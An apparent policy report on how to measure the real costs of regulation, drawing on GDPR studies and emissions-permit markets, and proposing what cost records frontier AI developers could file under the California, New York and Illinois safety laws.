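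For a single AI law, the spread of forecast errors matters more than their average. Forecasts in the sample ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times that cost, so lowering every forecast by a standard percentage would do little to correct errors of that size.

Cost forecasts from the affected industry have a worse record than regulators' forecasts. Simpson cites a 1997 review by the economist Hart Hodges of industry cost estimates for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost.

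### Company accounts and surveys

An evaluator might start with companies' accounts to estimate what a rule actually cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Frey and Presidente, who found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has restricted how firms collect, use and store personal data since May 2018. Profits reflect costs that nobody records as compliance, such as lost advertising revenue. But a fall in profits doesn't show which part of the law caused it, or whether the loss came from using more resources or from losing business to competitors.

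The compliance spending that companies report can fall far short of the true cost or exceed it. Harrington and colleagues cite two studies of how much a firm's total costs rise for each dollar of pollution spending it reports. The estimate was as high as $12 for the steel industry and 80 cents across 11 industries. The lower figure suggests that some of the spending saved money elsewhere in the plant.

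AI developers' accounts would have the same problem. A single training run can make a model both safer and more useful, so someone has to decide how much of its cost to count as safety spending. A developer may want its safety costs to look large before a vote on a strict rule, and also when customers ask how seriously it takes safety. Neither situation gives it a reason to leave out work it would have done anyway.

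Surveys that ask firms directly put the cost of complying with the GDPR at anywhere from $1.7 million for smaller businesses to $70 million for large ones, according to *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers about the law. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Adding up compliance hours would miss both effects. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates the damage.

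A survey of frontier developers would have only a few respondents, all with a stake in the result, and their answers couldn't be kept anonymous.

Both methods are also sensitive to timing, because safety techniques change so fast. Anthropic's filters went from adding about 24% to the compute needed to run a model to adding about 1%. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models, before filtering, and makes that switch at the end of April. Its accounts for the year would show filters adding about 9%, or $87 million, which is far from the rate either before or after the switch. A forecaster who used that figure for the following year would overestimate the cost by $77 million.

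### Comparing covered firms with others

Neither accounts nor surveys show what firms would have done without the rule. Economists estimate this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares firms that the rule covers with similar firms that it doesn't. They subtract the change at the uncovered firms from the change at the covered firms, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

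Demirer and colleagues studied the GDPR using monthly records from a large cloud-computing company for 2015 to 2021. They compared firms operating only in the EU with firms in the same industries operating only in the United States. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the US firms.

The researchers then had to convert those quantities into a cost. In their model, a firm combines data and computing and chooses the cheapest mix. If firms can't easily replace data with computing, even a modest shift away from data implies that data has become a good deal more expensive. The researchers estimated how easily firms could substitute one for the other from how firms had responded to changes in cloud prices, and concluded that the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data.

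Data made up 23% of firms' spending on data and computing, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 3.9%. Data and computing are a small part of most firms' costs. Total variable costs therefore rose by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers, or €18.1 billion a year across the EU industries studied. A law that cut data storage by a quarter had raised production costs by less than 1%. If a safety law led AI developers to release a quarter fewer models, an evaluator would need a similar calculation to estimate the law's cost.

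The study excludes multinational companies to get a clean comparison, so its estimate may not apply to frontier developers, which sell their models worldwide. The estimate also omits any loss of innovation, which may be the largest cost that opponents of AI rules have in mind.

Janßen and colleagues looked for lost innovation using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. They estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by 32%.

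Their study had no comparison group. Apps unaffected by the law are hard to find because it applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at the same time, for the first time in ten years. The number of apps in Google's store began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, with a drop of more than 116,000 in one day. Apple's store lost 8% of its apps before the law took effect and only about a tenth over the quarters after it.

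The GDPR also covers apps sold in Apple's store, so the store works better as a check than as an untouched comparison group. If the law had made a third of apps unviable, many should have disappeared from Apple's store as well. The Oxford researchers accept that the law may have ended some apps, which fits the German survey, but Google probably accounts for a good deal of the one-third figure.

An AI law would raise the same doubts. A new generation of models, a jump in chip prices or a serious accident could change developers' safety spending in the month the law took effect. Comparing covered developers with uncovered ones would help to separate the law's effect from these other causes, but hardly any developers are uncovered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national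 standard, since developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. The uncovered developers are smaller American companies and some foreign ones, which differ from the covered companies in many ways besides whether the law applies to them.

There are also too few developers for ordinary statistics. Suppose a law covers three developers and leaves out three similar ones. Even if spending rose more at every covered developer than at any of the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six.

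The states' different starting dates may help a little. If the other laws don't change before then, the yearly audit will be the main new duty for large developers in January 2028, so comparing their compliance costs in 2027 and 2028 could give a fair estimate of what the audit costs. This comparison couldn't show the cost of safety testing, which developers were doing long before any of the laws.

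### Permit prices

The price in a permit market publicly indicates marginal cost, but it doesn't measure total cost. In the three-developer example, permits cost $12 million each and the developers removed 21 units of risk. Multiplying the two gives $252 million, twice the $126 million they actually spent, because most units cost less to remove than the last one.

Fraas and colleagues note that the permit price can also differ from marginal cost because of limits on trading, permits that firms save for later, or companies large enough to move the market. In the sulphur dioxide market, companies traded with one another less than EPA expected, so marginal costs differed between plants even though every plant faced the same price. A low price also may not reflect better techniques. About two million tons of the sulphur dioxide reductions would have happened without the law, partly because of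 railway deregulation.

Under a tax, the evaluator already knows the marginal cost but must measure how much firms reduce harm. For AI, that again requires assessing the risk, which is difficult.

Without a permit market for AI, the closest thing to a public price for compliance is the fee an outside tester or auditor charges. These fees don't include what a developer spends on its own staff or loses by delaying a release.

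### What to record from the day a law passes

Fourteen of the 28 studies in the Fraas review concern two permit programmes for power stations. Economists chose these programmes largely because American agencies publish detailed records of every plant's equipment, operating costs and emissions. Fraas and colleagues conclude that officials should plan the later study when they adopt a rule, including what to measure, by what method and with what data. In the Netherlands, cost forecasts for eight environmental rules totalled just over €12 billion, only 13% above the later estimate, and Simpson reports that researchers attributed the small gap to the country's unusually good statistics.

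For a frontier AI law, each covered developer could file a short record every quarter.

| Item | What the developer records | What it lets an evaluator work out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety | Chip-hours for tests and for filters, listed separately, and chip-hours for running models | Resource cost, and how it changes as use grows |
| Refusals | Share of requests refused, and how many in a random sample were harmless | Performance cost to users |
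| Staff hours | Hours spent on testing, repairs, security, reports and audits | Safety work as distinct from paperwork |
| Delays | Release date planned before testing began, actual date, and the reason for any gap | Lost profit from waiting |
| Technique | The method in use and the one it replaced | Whether costs fell because of a better method or less work |
| Date and reason of adoption | The day the method went live, and whether the developer adopted it for the law, for its own policy or to save money | Induced technical change |

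The last two rows take almost no effort to fill in, and they would let an evaluator avoid a misleading yearly average for a developer that switches filters in April. A developer could present its reason for adopting a technique in a flattering way, so the evaluator should compare the stated reason with engineers' notes from the time. To measure refusals, the developer should also run a fixed set of harmless requests once with the safeguards on and once with them off. The difference in refusal rates shows the safeguards' effect, even if customers' questions have changed.

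The records need to begin before the law takes effect. Each developer could also give the regulator a sealed statement of the safety work it would plan to do over the next two years without the law. If a developer later attributed all its testing to the law, it would have to explain why its statement already included most of that testing. A developer might still understate its plans to make the law look expensive, but its earlier public promises would limit how much it could understate them.

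With so few companies, publishing the results can reveal what each one spent. If a regulator published total spending for two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The regulator could instead publish percentage changes and let approved researchers see the full records under a duty of confidentiality.

Illinois's audits could supply part of this. Auditors will have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. A developer must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it and keep the report for the life of the model plus five years (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must also publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. Those notices will show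 evaluators when developers changed their safety methods, at least where the framework describes them.

The audit reports won't include costs unless the state asks for them. The text that the Illinois General Assembly published before the bill became law requires an audit report to cover whether the developer complied, where it fell short, how good its internal controls are and how the auditor did the work. It doesn't require spending figures, and an auditor might struggle to argue that cost records are necessary for checking compliance.

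The same text requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from January 2029 and recommend changes to the law, so the agency could propose adding a page of cost figures for the auditor to check. By then, developers would have to supply the figures for 2027, the last year without audits, from memory. Illinois could avoid that by asking developers to start keeping the records voluntarily in January 2027, when they first have to register with the agency.

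The bill also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests. Researchers could not get cost figures from those papers, so the state would need to put the figures in a separate document with its own access rules.
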